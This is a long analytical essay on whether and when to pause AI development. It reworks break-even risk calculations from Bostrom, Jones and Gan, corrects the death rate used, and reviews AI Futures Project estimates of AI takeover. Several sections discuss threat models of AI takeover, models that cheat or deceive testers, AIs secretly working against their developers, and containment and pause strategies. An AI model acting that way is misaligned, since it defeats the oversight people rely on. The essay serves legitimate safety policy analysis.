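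One of Jones's results seems to contradict the impersonal case for delay. When the planner discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 falls to 3 percent if AI only makes people rich, but jumps to 91 percent if AI also halves the death rate, because every future generation would live longer too and the model's population would grow faster forever. The 91 percent figure is so high because the planner's only alternative is to give up those benefits permanently. If the planner could wait a year and still get them, the delay would lose less than a millionth of a future lasting a million years, and even a tiny gain in safety would justify it. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall and that his limits apply once it can't, so they are not break-even risks for a pause.

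The extension of this model that allows for pauses, whose code needed correcting, also tests a fixed six-month pause. It assumes that AI brings 30 percent annual growth and that the pause lowers AI's annual extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The effect on total welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.3 percent. The pause raises welfare only if the utility function's curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The choice of utility function can therefore change whether a pause is beneficial, even when everyone agrees on the risk and on how much the pause lowers it.

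### What people alive today want

Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper have mostly attacked its choice of the person-affecting view. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper sets future generations aside and still reads as advice to hurry. He calls the paper's statement that it takes only this view a "deniability clause" because he expects Bostrom to disown the advice whenever someone challenges it. In the discussion below the paper's online version, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He examined it because it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view.

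Jan Kulveit raised a more specific problem in the same discussion, which is that people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting, that concern for parents favors hurrying, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. The second answer is unconvincing because if someone alive today wants humanity to outlast them, that is an existing person's preference, and a person-affecting view that respects preferences has to count it.

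How strongly people want humanity to continue remains unclear. One commenter took falling birth rates and politics focused on the living as signs that the wish is weak. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. His opponent answered that governments do plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. That seems right to me, because the spending shows that people discount the future heavily but not that they are indifferent to extinction.

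The same opponent asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Their lives were short, so by that reasoning they should have staked humanity's existence on a slim chance of near-immortality. If they had lost, nobody would be alive today. On a strict person-affecting view, our absence wouldn't count as a loss, since we didn't exist yet. I think this is a good reason not to decide the question on that view alone.

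Häggström also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Calculating a break-even risk can't settle whether consent is needed. A surgeon may be correct that an operation would lengthen a patient's life and still have no right to perform it without permission.

The models also simplify what a failed launch would do. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If it killed half of humanity and the survivors still got their 1,400 years, the break-even chance of a takeover would rise from 19 percent to 37 percent. Someone with an impersonal view could not accept more risk for this reason, because an irreversible loss of control could ruin the long-term future even if nobody died. Several commenters feared outcomes worse than death, such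 as permanent servitude to an AI or to whoever controls it. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the break-even risk would fall to 9 percent, and the best delay for a 20 percent risk would grow from eight months to about seven years.

Most people probably care about both their own lives and humanity's survival. The reader who calculated the 11-year wait in the previous section tested such a mixture by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the same sacrifice extends the best delay from 9 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent.

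The formula can also include a mixed view by valuing humanity's survival in years of life per person. If survival is worth 1,400 years, as much as a successful launch gives each person, the best delay for a 20 percent risk is about seven years. If it is worth ten times as much, the best delay is about 21 years. Anyone doing this calculation should choose the value of survival before looking at the delay it produces.

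## Estimating what a year of delay costs

Most of the recommended delays from Bostrom's formula were calculated by assuming that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.75 percent, and using it makes a pause look much better.

### How many people die in a year

UN demographers project 63.6 million deaths in 2026, or about 174,000 a day, according to Statistics Times' *world death and birth rate* (2025). That is roughly 0.77 percent of the world's 8.30 billion people (Statistics Times, *Demographics of World*, 2026). Around 3 million of the dead are babies born that same year. A calculation that counts only people already alive should exclude them, which lowers the rate to slightly below 0.75 percent. These projections come from the UN's 2024 edition, the latest available. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) lists July 2027 as the expected date of its next update.

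Bostrom gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, but his formula uses an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, which he derived from an average of 40 remaining years of life. At that rate, 205 million people would die in the coming year, or about 560,000 a day.

The average remaining lifespan is a poor guide to how many people will die soon. With an average of 40 years, for example, nobody would die for four decades if everyone had exactly 40 years left. In real populations some people die every year, mostly in old age, so the death rate depends heavily on how many people are old. *All countries* (2026), from the French demographic institute INED, reports that life expectancy is 15 years higher in Europe than in Africa, yet 11.4 of every 1,000 Europeans die each year, compared with 7.5 of every 1,000 Africans. Europe's rate is higher because 21 percent of its people are 65 or over, compared with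 4 percent in Africa.

### The break-even risk at the present death rate

The break-even formula compares launching today with launching slightly later. The only deaths that matter to that comparison are those in between, so the right value of m0 is the current death rate of the people the calculation covers. With safety progress at 10 percent a year (r = 0.105), the formula gives

(0.0075 − 0.0007) / (0.0075 + 0.105) = 6 percent,

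instead of 19 percent. At a launch risk of 20 percent, a year of waiting still gains about 30 years of expected life per person, but it now loses 8 years instead of 28.

Estimates for longer delays need a death rate that rises as today's population ages. The UN projects a worldwide rate of 0.95 percent by 2050. The rate rises faster among people alive today, because no newborns join them. Subtracting about 5 million deaths a year among people born after today leaves a rate of roughly 0.9 percent in ten years, 1.2 percent in 20 and 2.5 percent in 50, so Bostrom's rate is about right for the 2070s.

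The table compares his constant rate with one that closely fits those figures. The second rate starts at 0.75 percent and is multiplied by 1.024 each year.

| Safety progress per year | Break-even risk today, at 2.5% deaths | At 0.75% deaths | Best delay at 20% risk: constant rate / rising rate | At 50% risk: constant rate / rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% | none / none | none / 10 years |
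| 5% | 32% | 12% | none / 7 years | 8.8 years / 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 6% | 8 months / 9 years | 9.4 years / 16 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 2.6 years / 4.2 years | 3.9 years / 5.5 years |

Some of these longer delays add far more to expected life than others. At a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, waiting nine years raises it from 1,120 years to about 1,207. At a 50 percent risk and 1 percent progress, waiting ten years raises it only from 700 years to about 714.

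The correction also narrows the gap between the two moral views. At a 20 percent risk, someone who counts only the life-years of existing people should wait nine years, up from the earlier estimate of eight months. Someone who wants humanity to survive should still wait about 30 years. The correction also lowers the estimated share of people alive today who would die during a 30-year wait, from more than half to about 28 percent.

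Nobody raised this point in the long discussion under the online version of Bostrom's paper. His general reply to complaints about his numbers was that readers shouldn't focus on the exact outputs, because the models illustrate patterns. After the correction, both very slow and very fast safety progress still shorten the best delay. His conclusion that the best delays are usually modest is less well supported, since two of the delays in the table are now 16 and 20 years. The 97 percent limit for launching now rather than never doesn't change, because it depends on the 40-year average and not on when the deaths occur.

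The correction is smaller when people are impatient. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the break-even risk at 10 percent progress falls from 25 percent to about 15.5 percent. People in that version of the model are waiting for a better life as well as trying to survive until the launch, and a lower death rate helps only with survival.

### What happens if the death rate changes

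Bostrom considers changes in mortality only if they start when a system is ready to launch. He thinks a sudden change at that point is more likely to raise mortality than lower it. AI just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a war, while new medicines would need long trials and then years to reach most of the world.

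In his more elaborate model, doubling the death rate to 5 percent shortens the best pause modestly, and cutting it to 1 in 1,400 lengthens the pause, but not dramatically. He says the cut has a small effect because most of the safety gains come soon after the system is ready, so a long wait adds little safety, and because a 3 percent discount rate makes people impatient even when they are in no danger of dying. With a 1.5 percent discount rate, the waits are longer, especially if the initial risk is very high.

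The simpler formula also gives a higher break-even risk when the death rate is higher. With the discount rate and the better life just described, the break-even risk is 35 percent if the death rate doubles from 2.5 to 5 percent, and 11 percent if the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400. The break-even risk stays above zero because even people who hardly ever die lose something by waiting for a life twice as good.

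Without much discounting, a medical breakthrough could justify a very long delay. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Launching superintelligence in 50 years might then be reasonable, because five years at today's death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it equal 9.5 years at today's rate.

One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the speed of safety work in great detail. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, that expensive treatments would be hard to get to enough people to matter globally, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed up progress. He took the last point as a reason to pause as late as possible, if at all. People would have more capable models to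 use during a later pause, so fewer should die in each year of waiting.

### How many of those deaths a pause would cause

The launch model charges every death during the wait to the delay, which gives only an upper limit.

Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he holds the optimistic view that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, even a short delay could affect tens of millions of people.

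Past gains in life expectancy have been much slower. Inter Press Service, using UN figures, reports that a 65-year-old could expect 11 more years of life in 1950 and can expect 18 today, a gain of about five weeks per calendar year. If AI made this progress ten times faster, the gain would be about 11 months a year, and a 65-year-old would lose about ten months of life from a one-year pause that returned medicine to its old pace. This is a large loss, but far smaller than the centuries of life lost by each person who dies during the wait in Bostrom's model.

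Drug trials are one reason for the slowness. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to design a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and went from a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months. More than four years later, Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* (2025) on a 12-week trial with 71 patients, which is small enough that larger trials are needed before doctors can use the drug widely. Candidates can also fail late. In May 2025, the AI drug company Recursion dropped a leading drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels because longer follow-up hadn't confirmed the early signs of benefit.

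Slow trials alone mostly change when the deaths from a pause happen, not how many there are. Few people would get new cures during the pause anyway, but fewer would get them in the years that follow. Suppose AI medicine eventually prevents 40 million deaths a year, after a ten-year build-up in which the number grows by 4 million annually. If the build-up starts a year late, 4 million more people die in each of those ten years. That totals 40 million, as many as would die from a one-year delay if there were no build-up. These deaths would also occur in the 2030s, when more people will die each year than now.

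Medical progress that continues during the pause lowers the toll. Biologists can keep using existing models, and hospitals can keep testing drugs those models helped find. If trials are the bottleneck, hospitals will have a backlog of promising drugs to test, and a one-year pause in frontier development might delay cures by only a few months. This argument gets weaker as the pause gets longer, because the backlog runs down. It is also weaker if better AI would have made the trials themselves faster.

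The toll of a delay is also lower if many people would have died even with AI. Curing the major diseases would not necessarily stop aging, and someone saved from cancer at 85 may die of something else at 88. Treatments may also reach only some people, as another of Bostrom's commenters warned, because they are too expensive or because governments keep them from rival countries.

These considerations combine into a simple estimate:

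deaths caused by a year's pause = yearly deaths × share that AI would eventually prevent × years by which the pause delays the cures.

If AI would eventually prevent two-thirds of deaths and a one-year pause delays the cures by six months, the pause causes about 21 million deaths, a third of the world's annual total. The two-thirds and the six months are both guesses. Slowing frontier progress to half speed instead of pausing it would delay the cures less, because each calendar year would lose only half a year of progress.

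### Catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI

The ordinary death rate already includes disasters of the size seen in recent decades. The UN's figures since 1950 show two clear jumps, in 1959–60 during China's great famine and in 2020–21 during the Covid pandemic. Covid raised the global death rate from 0.75 percent in 2019 to 0.88 percent in 2021. The calculation still needs to include the chance of a far worse disaster.

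Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery, over the next hundred years. He puts it at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for all natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. A probability P over a century corresponds to an annual rate of −ln(1 − P)/100, which gives 0.034 percent a year for engineered pandemics, 0.001 percent for nuclear war and 0.0001 percent for natural disasters. All his categories except AI, including unforeseen dangers, add up to 0.09 percent a year, close to the 0.1 percent in Binder's example in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

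Other forecasters are less worried. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a median estimate of 1 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI. Experts on the various dangers gave 6 percent and 3 percent. Subtracting the AI risk from the total is a crude way to estimate the remaining risk, but it gives about 0.008 percent a year for the superforecasters and 0.04 percent for the experts. At 10 percent safety progress, the formula that counts only human survival gives a break-even risk of 0.08 percent with the superforecasters' rate and 0.9 percent with Ord's. Human extinction has never happened, so forecasters have no track record in predicting it, and a tenfold difference between their estimates is not surprising.

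Bostrom points out that a large nuclear war or a bad engineered pandemic would also be devastating for people alive today, even if civilization later recovered. The superforecasters' answers imply about a 0.09 percent chance each year that something other than AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. If such events killed a fifth of all people on average, they would add less than 0.02 percentage points to a person's annual chance of dying, which is small compared with 0.75. One of Bostrom's commenters guessed that nuclear war and similar disasters might have a 1 percent chance of happening each year. If half of humanity died each time, they would add half a point and raise the total danger of waiting by two-thirds.

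An estimate of the harm from delay should include only the risks that a successful launch would have removed. If superintelligence would remove only half the risk from war, pandemics and other background catastrophes, the estimate should include only half of the background rate. Even if it would remove all of that risk, background catastrophe alone can't justify a hurried launch at high risk. At Ord's rate, the total risk over thirty years is less than 3 percent, so nobody should accept a 20 percent launch risk just to avoid it.

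### Lost income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones puts a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's economic output per person, about $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026).

Suppose AI would eventually double incomes. As with the cures, a year's delay then loses one year of the full gain, which is $86,000 per American. Extra money matters less to richer people, so the loss is worth perhaps $60,000 at today's standard of living. At $10 million for a present-day life with about 40 years left, that is equivalent to a 0.6 percent chance of death, nearly as bad as a year of ordinary deaths. But if a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, they lose about 35 times as many years by dying, and the same loss of income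 is only as bad as a 0.02 percent chance of missing that future. Lost income therefore matters a great deal only if AI brings wealth without much longer lives.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below express each loss as a percentage of the value of a successful launch to people alive today. A total of 1 means a year's delay is about as bad for them as losing 1 percent of that value. All three cases assume that a successful launch greatly extends life.

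- In the low case, AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, and a one-year pause delays the cures by three months. The background danger is close to the superforecasters' figure, and AI would double incomes.
- The middle case has two-thirds of deaths prevented, a six-month delay to the cures, a background danger close to Ord's estimate, and a fourfold rise in incomes.
- In the high case, AI would prevent practically every death, starting in the mid-2030s, and the pause delays this by a full year. There is also a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that kills half of humanity, which AI would have averted, and incomes would rise tenfold.

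| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Other catastrophes | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lost income | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total cost of a year's delay | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| Deaths caused by slower medicine | 8 million | 21 million | 75 million |
| Break-even risk, 1% safety progress | 11% | 28% | 59% |
| Break-even risk, 10% safety progress | 1.1% | 3.5% | 12% |

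The break-even risks come from a simplified formula, c/(c + r), where c is the total cost as a fraction (0.0038 in the middle case). The formula leaves out the year of ordinary life that people gain by waiting because it is tiny compared with a 1,400-year future.

Even the high estimate gives a lower break-even risk than the 19 percent derived from Bostrom's constant death rate. The high estimate is 12 times the low one, mostly because the two differ on how many deaths the pause would cause. On the impersonal view, nearly all of that difference becomes irrelevant, leaving only the chance of extinction or permanent collapse, which is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1 percent a year.

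## Estimating how fast safety work lowers the risk

Estimates of how much safety work achieves in a year vary even more than estimates of the harm from a year's delay, and none of the safety estimates is based on measurement. Using the middle estimate of harm from delay, raising the rate of safety progress from 1 to 50 percent a year lowers the break-even risk from 28 percent to about half a percent.

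### What the rate measures

The rate at which safety work lowers the risk compares the risk of launching on a certain date with the risk of launching a year later, and only one of those launches can happen. Aviation engineers can test whether a change made flying safer by counting crashes per million flights before and after it. Nobody can test AI safety work this way, because an AI catastrophe has never happened and extinction could happen only once.

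Researchers can measure how models behave, such as how often they cheat on a task or deceive a tester. A method that halves cheating in today's models would halve the risk of catastrophe only if cheating of that kind were the whole danger and the method worked equally well on far stronger models. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. He grants that Amodei's case that such research is highly productive is a reason for optimism, but says it doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on.

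The rate also depends on how much safety work people do during the pause, though extra computing power has diminishing returns. In Gan's scenario, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5 percent to 100 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

### The 75-to-40 example

Gan took his rate from an example by the AI Futures Project about the takeoff, the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government instead capped the risk each company could run, as judged by outside assessors, the chance would fall to about 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China. The project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty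 of alignment, and offers the numbers only "for the sake of example."

Gan first converts the probabilities into cumulative hazards, which are 1.386 for 75 percent and 0.511 for 40 percent. He then assumes that the regime has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power and the total amount of computing power standing still. The models already in use add 0.018 to the hazard during those months, so safety work has to bring the rest down to 0.493. If g is the fraction of later hazard that a month of work removes,

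1.386 × (1 − g)^12 = 0.493,

which gives g = 8.3 percent a month, or 64 percent a year.

That rate is the share of the hazard removed, but Bostrom's formula uses the share of the probability removed. If we ignore the small danger during the pause, a year of safety work at this rate lowers a 75 percent risk to 39 percent, a reduction of 48 percent, and a 10 percent risk to 3.7 percent, a reduction of 63 percent.

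The estimated rate depends on the 12-month duration as much as on the 75 and 40 percent risk figures. If lowering the risk to 40 percent took a two-year pause, the rate would be 4.4 percent a month, about half as high. The AI Futures Project also expects the regime to do more than provide extra time. It would give companies reasons to withdraw a model they catch misbehaving, to choose designs whose reasoning people can read, and to pay for better monitoring. If such measures contributed as much as the extra year, the year alone would remove about 40 percent of the hazard instead of 64 percent.

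Gan's rate also applies to a time when AI writes all the software, so using it for a pause that starts with much weaker models would be a mistake.

### Estimates for slower and faster takeoffs

A second set of judgments comes from comparing whole strategies. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, estimated the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under this plan and several faster ones. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces his figures, and the table converts them to the chance of a takeover. Here the takeoff ends when AI becomes capable of taking over.

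| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% |
| Domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| Sabotage of China's AI program | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that the international slowdown is substantially better than the faster plans in the table.

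This table doesn't directly show the rate of safety progress. Between the first two rows, the takeoff gets about five weeks longer and the risk falls by 15 points. Five weeks can't explain a drop that large, so most of it must come from a company that takes safety more seriously, which might get much of the same benefit without any delay.

Comparing the second row with the last is more informative. An extra 4.9 years lowers the risk from 60 to 28 percent, or by about 14 percent of the remaining risk per year. Even this rate probably overstates the effect of time alone, because under the international plan companies would also publish almost all their research, and outsiders could check how each frontier model was trained. The 14 percent is also an average, so some of those years could lower the risk far more than others.

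The same difficulty affects less formal estimates. One safety researcher, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 40 percent. He thought it might be around 20 percent if Anthropic had a three-month lead, and substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety. The drop from 40 to 20 percent depends on which company is ahead as well as on the three months.

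### A year or two, or many years

Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He saw little point in a delay in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do have these abilities, so researchers can observe the failures they want to prevent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the right choices can make the risks "very small."

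Lifland (2026) replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown. He doesn't think developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because a large reduction can still leave a large risk. At Gan's rate, two years of work lower a 75 percent risk to 16 percent, and reaching 1 percent takes nearly five years. If the risk starts at 10 percent, reaching 1 percent takes just over two years. Someone who starts from a low risk can therefore expect a year or two of work to be nearly enough, while someone who starts from a high risk expects to need much longer, even if they agree completely about how productive safety research is.

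If safety work lowered the remaining risk by 14 percent a year, two years would bring a 75 percent risk down only to 55 percent. Reaching 1 percent would take about 29 years from a starting risk of 75 percent, or about 15 years from 10 percent. At that rate, Lifland is right for both starting risks.

Neither of them has evidence that establishes how fast safety work lowers the risk. Amodei shows that researchers have better material to study than before, which is a reason to expect faster progress, but not how much faster. On the other side, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That is good evidence that much of the work remains, but weaker evidence about speed, since researchers without a plan today could find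 one next year or fail for decades.

The pacing measures under discussion would provide much less than a year of extra time. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to develop its successors. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. At Gan's rate, a four-month delay would remove 29 percent of the later hazard.

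### Faster progress once the system exists

All of these calculations assume that safety work lowers the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the rate to change sharply when developers first have a system they could launch as superintelligence, and he divides safety work into phases accordingly.

Before that point, researchers can study weaker models and develop theories, but they don't know which design they will have to make safe, so he expects moderate progress. Once the system exists, they can run it in confinement, look for the ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of progress that is still fast. By then researchers will have solved the easier problems, so he expects progress to return to roughly its earlier speed for several years and then become very slow.

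The final risk is the starting risk multiplied by the fraction of it that each phase leaves. The table shows this calculation for a starting risk of 50 percent. The phase lengths and rates are illustrative and are not Bostrom's.

| Phase | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| First burst | 3 months | 75% | 27% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 30% | 19% |
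| Slower progress | 4 years | 5% | 16% |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 1% | falls by under 0.2 points a year |

In this example, a 15-month pause lowers the risk by about 20 points if it comes after the system exists, but by only about two and a half points if it comes before. If only one pause of that length is possible, it should come after the system exists.

How long the late pause should last depends on how much is lost by waiting. With Bostrom's basic model and his 2.5 percent death rate, the best pause in the example ends after 15 months, when progress slows to 5 percent a year. With the previous section's middle estimate of the loss, the best pause also includes the four slower years, for a total of five and a quarter years. In Bostrom's own calculations, which also include a 3 percent discount rate, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

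Bostrom also argues for hurrying through the first phase, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one of his scenarios, the system would exist in five years by default, but for some levels of risk the best plan is to launch it after only 1.3 years. The case for hurrying is weaker than the case for a late pause, because it depends on more than a late burst of safety progress. In the example, skipping one of the first five years raises the final risk by about one percentage point. At Bostrom's death rate, getting the benefits a year earlier is worth that added risk. At the middle cost estimate, the year saved is worth only about a third of a point, so hurrying is a mistake, though pausing late is still right.

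A late pause also gives developers time to test the system. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Suppose developers think a system is equally likely to carry a 5 percent risk or an 80 percent risk, for an average of 42.5 percent. If it passes one test, the chance that it is the dangerous kind drops from 50 to 17 percent, and the average risk falls to 18 percent. The test doesn't make the system safer, but it lets developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, which a fixed launch date wouldn't allow. Testing only helps if developers are willing to act on a failure.

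### Why earlier work may be worth more

If safety work always lowered the risk at the same rate and only the launch were dangerous, the timing of that work would not affect the final risk. Whether safety work removes a tenth of the risk in 2027 or in 2030, the same amount remains at a launch in 2031. The argument for pausing late therefore depends on late research being more productive than early research.

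Early research has an added advantage if the models before superintelligence are dangerous too, because what researchers learn at the start makes every later model safer, while a late pause can't reduce risks already taken. Pausing at the start is therefore best in Gan's scenario, unless stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also loses value.

The estimate depends mainly on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to superintelligence. If a year of research would cut the hazard from today's models by 30 percent, but only half of the knowledge applies to superintelligence, that year would cut superintelligence's hazard by only 16 percent. The researcher who gave the 40 percent estimate doubts that current methods would work at all on systems vastly smarter than people. Amodei sees today's models as a rich source of lessons about how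 to build AI well, but this helps later only if many of those lessons still apply.

Some early research is useful because it makes a later pause productive. People who have already built good tests and ways of confining an AI can start work as soon as the dangerous system exists, instead of spending the burst phase on preparation.

The AI Futures Project agrees with Bostrom that extra time is more valuable late in the takeoff, because the risk of going too fast is higher then and smarter AIs can help with alignment. It criticizes rules that limit capability research to a fixed share of computing power, because they add most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a rough plan for a leading AI company with a short lead, applies the same idea. The company would pause by default once its AIs are capable enough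 to take over safety research, though they might not yet be trustworthy enough.

That plan works only if the company can contain its AIs until then. If its containment methods would fail on weaker models, waiting for stronger ones could cause the catastrophe that the pause is supposed to prevent. The company should also pause earlier if it has a large lead, because it can then spend time at both stages.

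### AI doing the safety research

AI's contribution to safety research could change the rate more than anything else. Suppose AI makes four-fifths of the work ten times faster, but people still have to do the remaining fifth, such as checking results, at their old speed. The work overall gets 3.6 times faster, and safety work that lowered the risk by 10 percent a year would lower it by 31 percent. Even if AI did its share instantly, the work would be only five times faster and the rate would be 41 percent.

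The human share is therefore important, and it may grow as the AIs get smarter. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* identifies human understanding as the likely bottleneck. If nobody can be sure that an AI isn't secretly working against its developers, they have to hold back its research until people understand that research well enough to trust it. Past a certain level, a more capable AI then produces more ideas but no more usable safety research. Under the plan, the company would keep raising capability only if AI ability, rather than human understanding, still limited the work and the company could reliably control the smarter systems.

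A pause can still be necessary when AI speeds up safety research. Without a pause, AI also speeds up capability research, so safety researchers get more done per month but have fewer months before dangerous systems arrive. During a pause, only the safety work speeds up. This advantage is lost if the pause begins before AI is much help with research, because safety researchers then go without the stronger models that would have come next.

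Safety researchers disagree about how much safety work can lower the risk. One guessed that applying fairly ordinary machine-learning research very well and at the right time could cut takeover risk from 50 to 5 percent. Another replied that a 90 percent reduction couldn't be right because the methods tend to succeed or fail together. Ten independent methods that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk would together remove 89 percent. If they all fail against the same kind of deception, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first.

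### Choosing a defensible range

It helps to ask one person for two risks instead of asking for a rate.

1. Ask for the risk if the launch happens on its expected date, and for the risk if it happens a year later. Who leads, what safeguards companies use and what the law requires should be the same in both cases. If the answers are 30 and 27 percent, the rate is 10 percent a year.
2. Specify what researchers would do in the extra year, how much computing power they would have and how strong the models they could study would be.
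3. Get a low, a middle and a high answer. The low one should describe a world in which methods developed during the pause don't work on superintelligence, or in which companies don't use them.
4. For a pause of more than a year or two, ask separately about later years, because the easier problems will be gone.

Until better evidence appears, it is reasonable to assume that a pause with active safety research lowers the risk by 1 to 50 percent a year, with 10 percent as a working middle value. The upper end is close to what Gan's rate implies at a 75 percent risk. The middle value is set somewhat below the 14 percent implied by Lifland's estimates because his slowest plan includes more than extra time. The lower end allows for a year that achieves almost nothing. A pause in which all computing power goes to customers belongs lower in the range, since Gan assumes that learning then continues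 at half its usual speed.

Averaging the ends of such a range can greatly overstate how much a long pause lowers the risk. If reductions of 1 percent and 50 percent a year are equally likely, the expected reduction in the first year is 25.5 percent, which is the right figure for a one-year pause. After ten years, about 90 percent of the risk remains at the slow rate and almost none at the fast rate, for an average of 45 percent. Applying 25.5 percent every year would leave only 5 percent. The right method is to calculate the remaining risk at each rate and then average the results.

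Deciding whether to pause often doesn't require an exact rate. Under the middle assumption about the harm from delay, a short pause is worthwhile at a 50 percent risk if a year of safety work removes more than 0.4 percent of that risk. The required rate rises to 1.5 percent at a 20 percent risk, 7 percent at a 5 percent risk and 31 percent at a 1 percent risk, so disagreement about how fast safety work lowers the risk matters most to people who think the risk is low.

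Some estimates are suspect because of how they were made, whatever their value. One warning sign is a rate calculated from test scores or published papers, with no argument about how those relate to catastrophe. Another is a comparison between a careless company now and a careful one later, because this attributes the effects of the company's greater care to the delay. Forecasters may also treat a passed test as if it had made the system safer, or assume that fast early progress will last for decades. An estimate is especially suspect if the forecaster would give the same rate for a pause with thousands of safety researchers at work and for one with none.

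## Counting the danger that continues during a pause

The launch models leave out any harm AI could do before launch, so a pause never adds to AI risk in these models. Gan replaces the single launch with a hazard of losing control that builds up month by month over the 18-month takeoff.

### How the danger builds up

In Gan's model, the hazard rate at any moment is

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S).

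F is the capability of the frontier, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use. The step hazard is k(F), the danger per unit of capability gained, multiplied by the pace, which is the capability gained per month. S is safety knowledge, measured by the protection it provides, so that adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

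Gan assumes that state and step hazard are equal throughout a full-speed takeoff. On the first day each is 0.00235 a month, for a total of 0.0047. By the last day the total would be 5.6 a month without safety knowledge. Safety knowledge has reached 1.55 by then, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.55), or about 0.21, and reduces it to 1.2 a month. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, because capability and the pace both rise steeply near the end.

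A pause sets the pace to zero, which removes the step hazard until development resumes. The state hazard continues from the current model's level and, as Gan explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), falls as researchers learn. The remaining danger is very small if the pause comes on the first day, but just before the end it is 0.6 a month, and a one-month pause at that point would carry about a 44 percent chance of catastrophe.

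### The value of a month

Whether a short pause lowers the total risk depends on three quantities:

- m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds.
- A is the hazard still ahead, meaning the cumulative hazard between now and the end of the takeoff if nobody pauses.
- w is the hazard of standing still, meaning the state hazard of the current model after protection.

Pausing for a month adds w to the cumulative hazard. It also adds m to the stock of knowledge, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−m). When m is small, this removes a fraction m of the hazard still ahead and saves mA. The net saving is therefore

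value of a month = mA − w.

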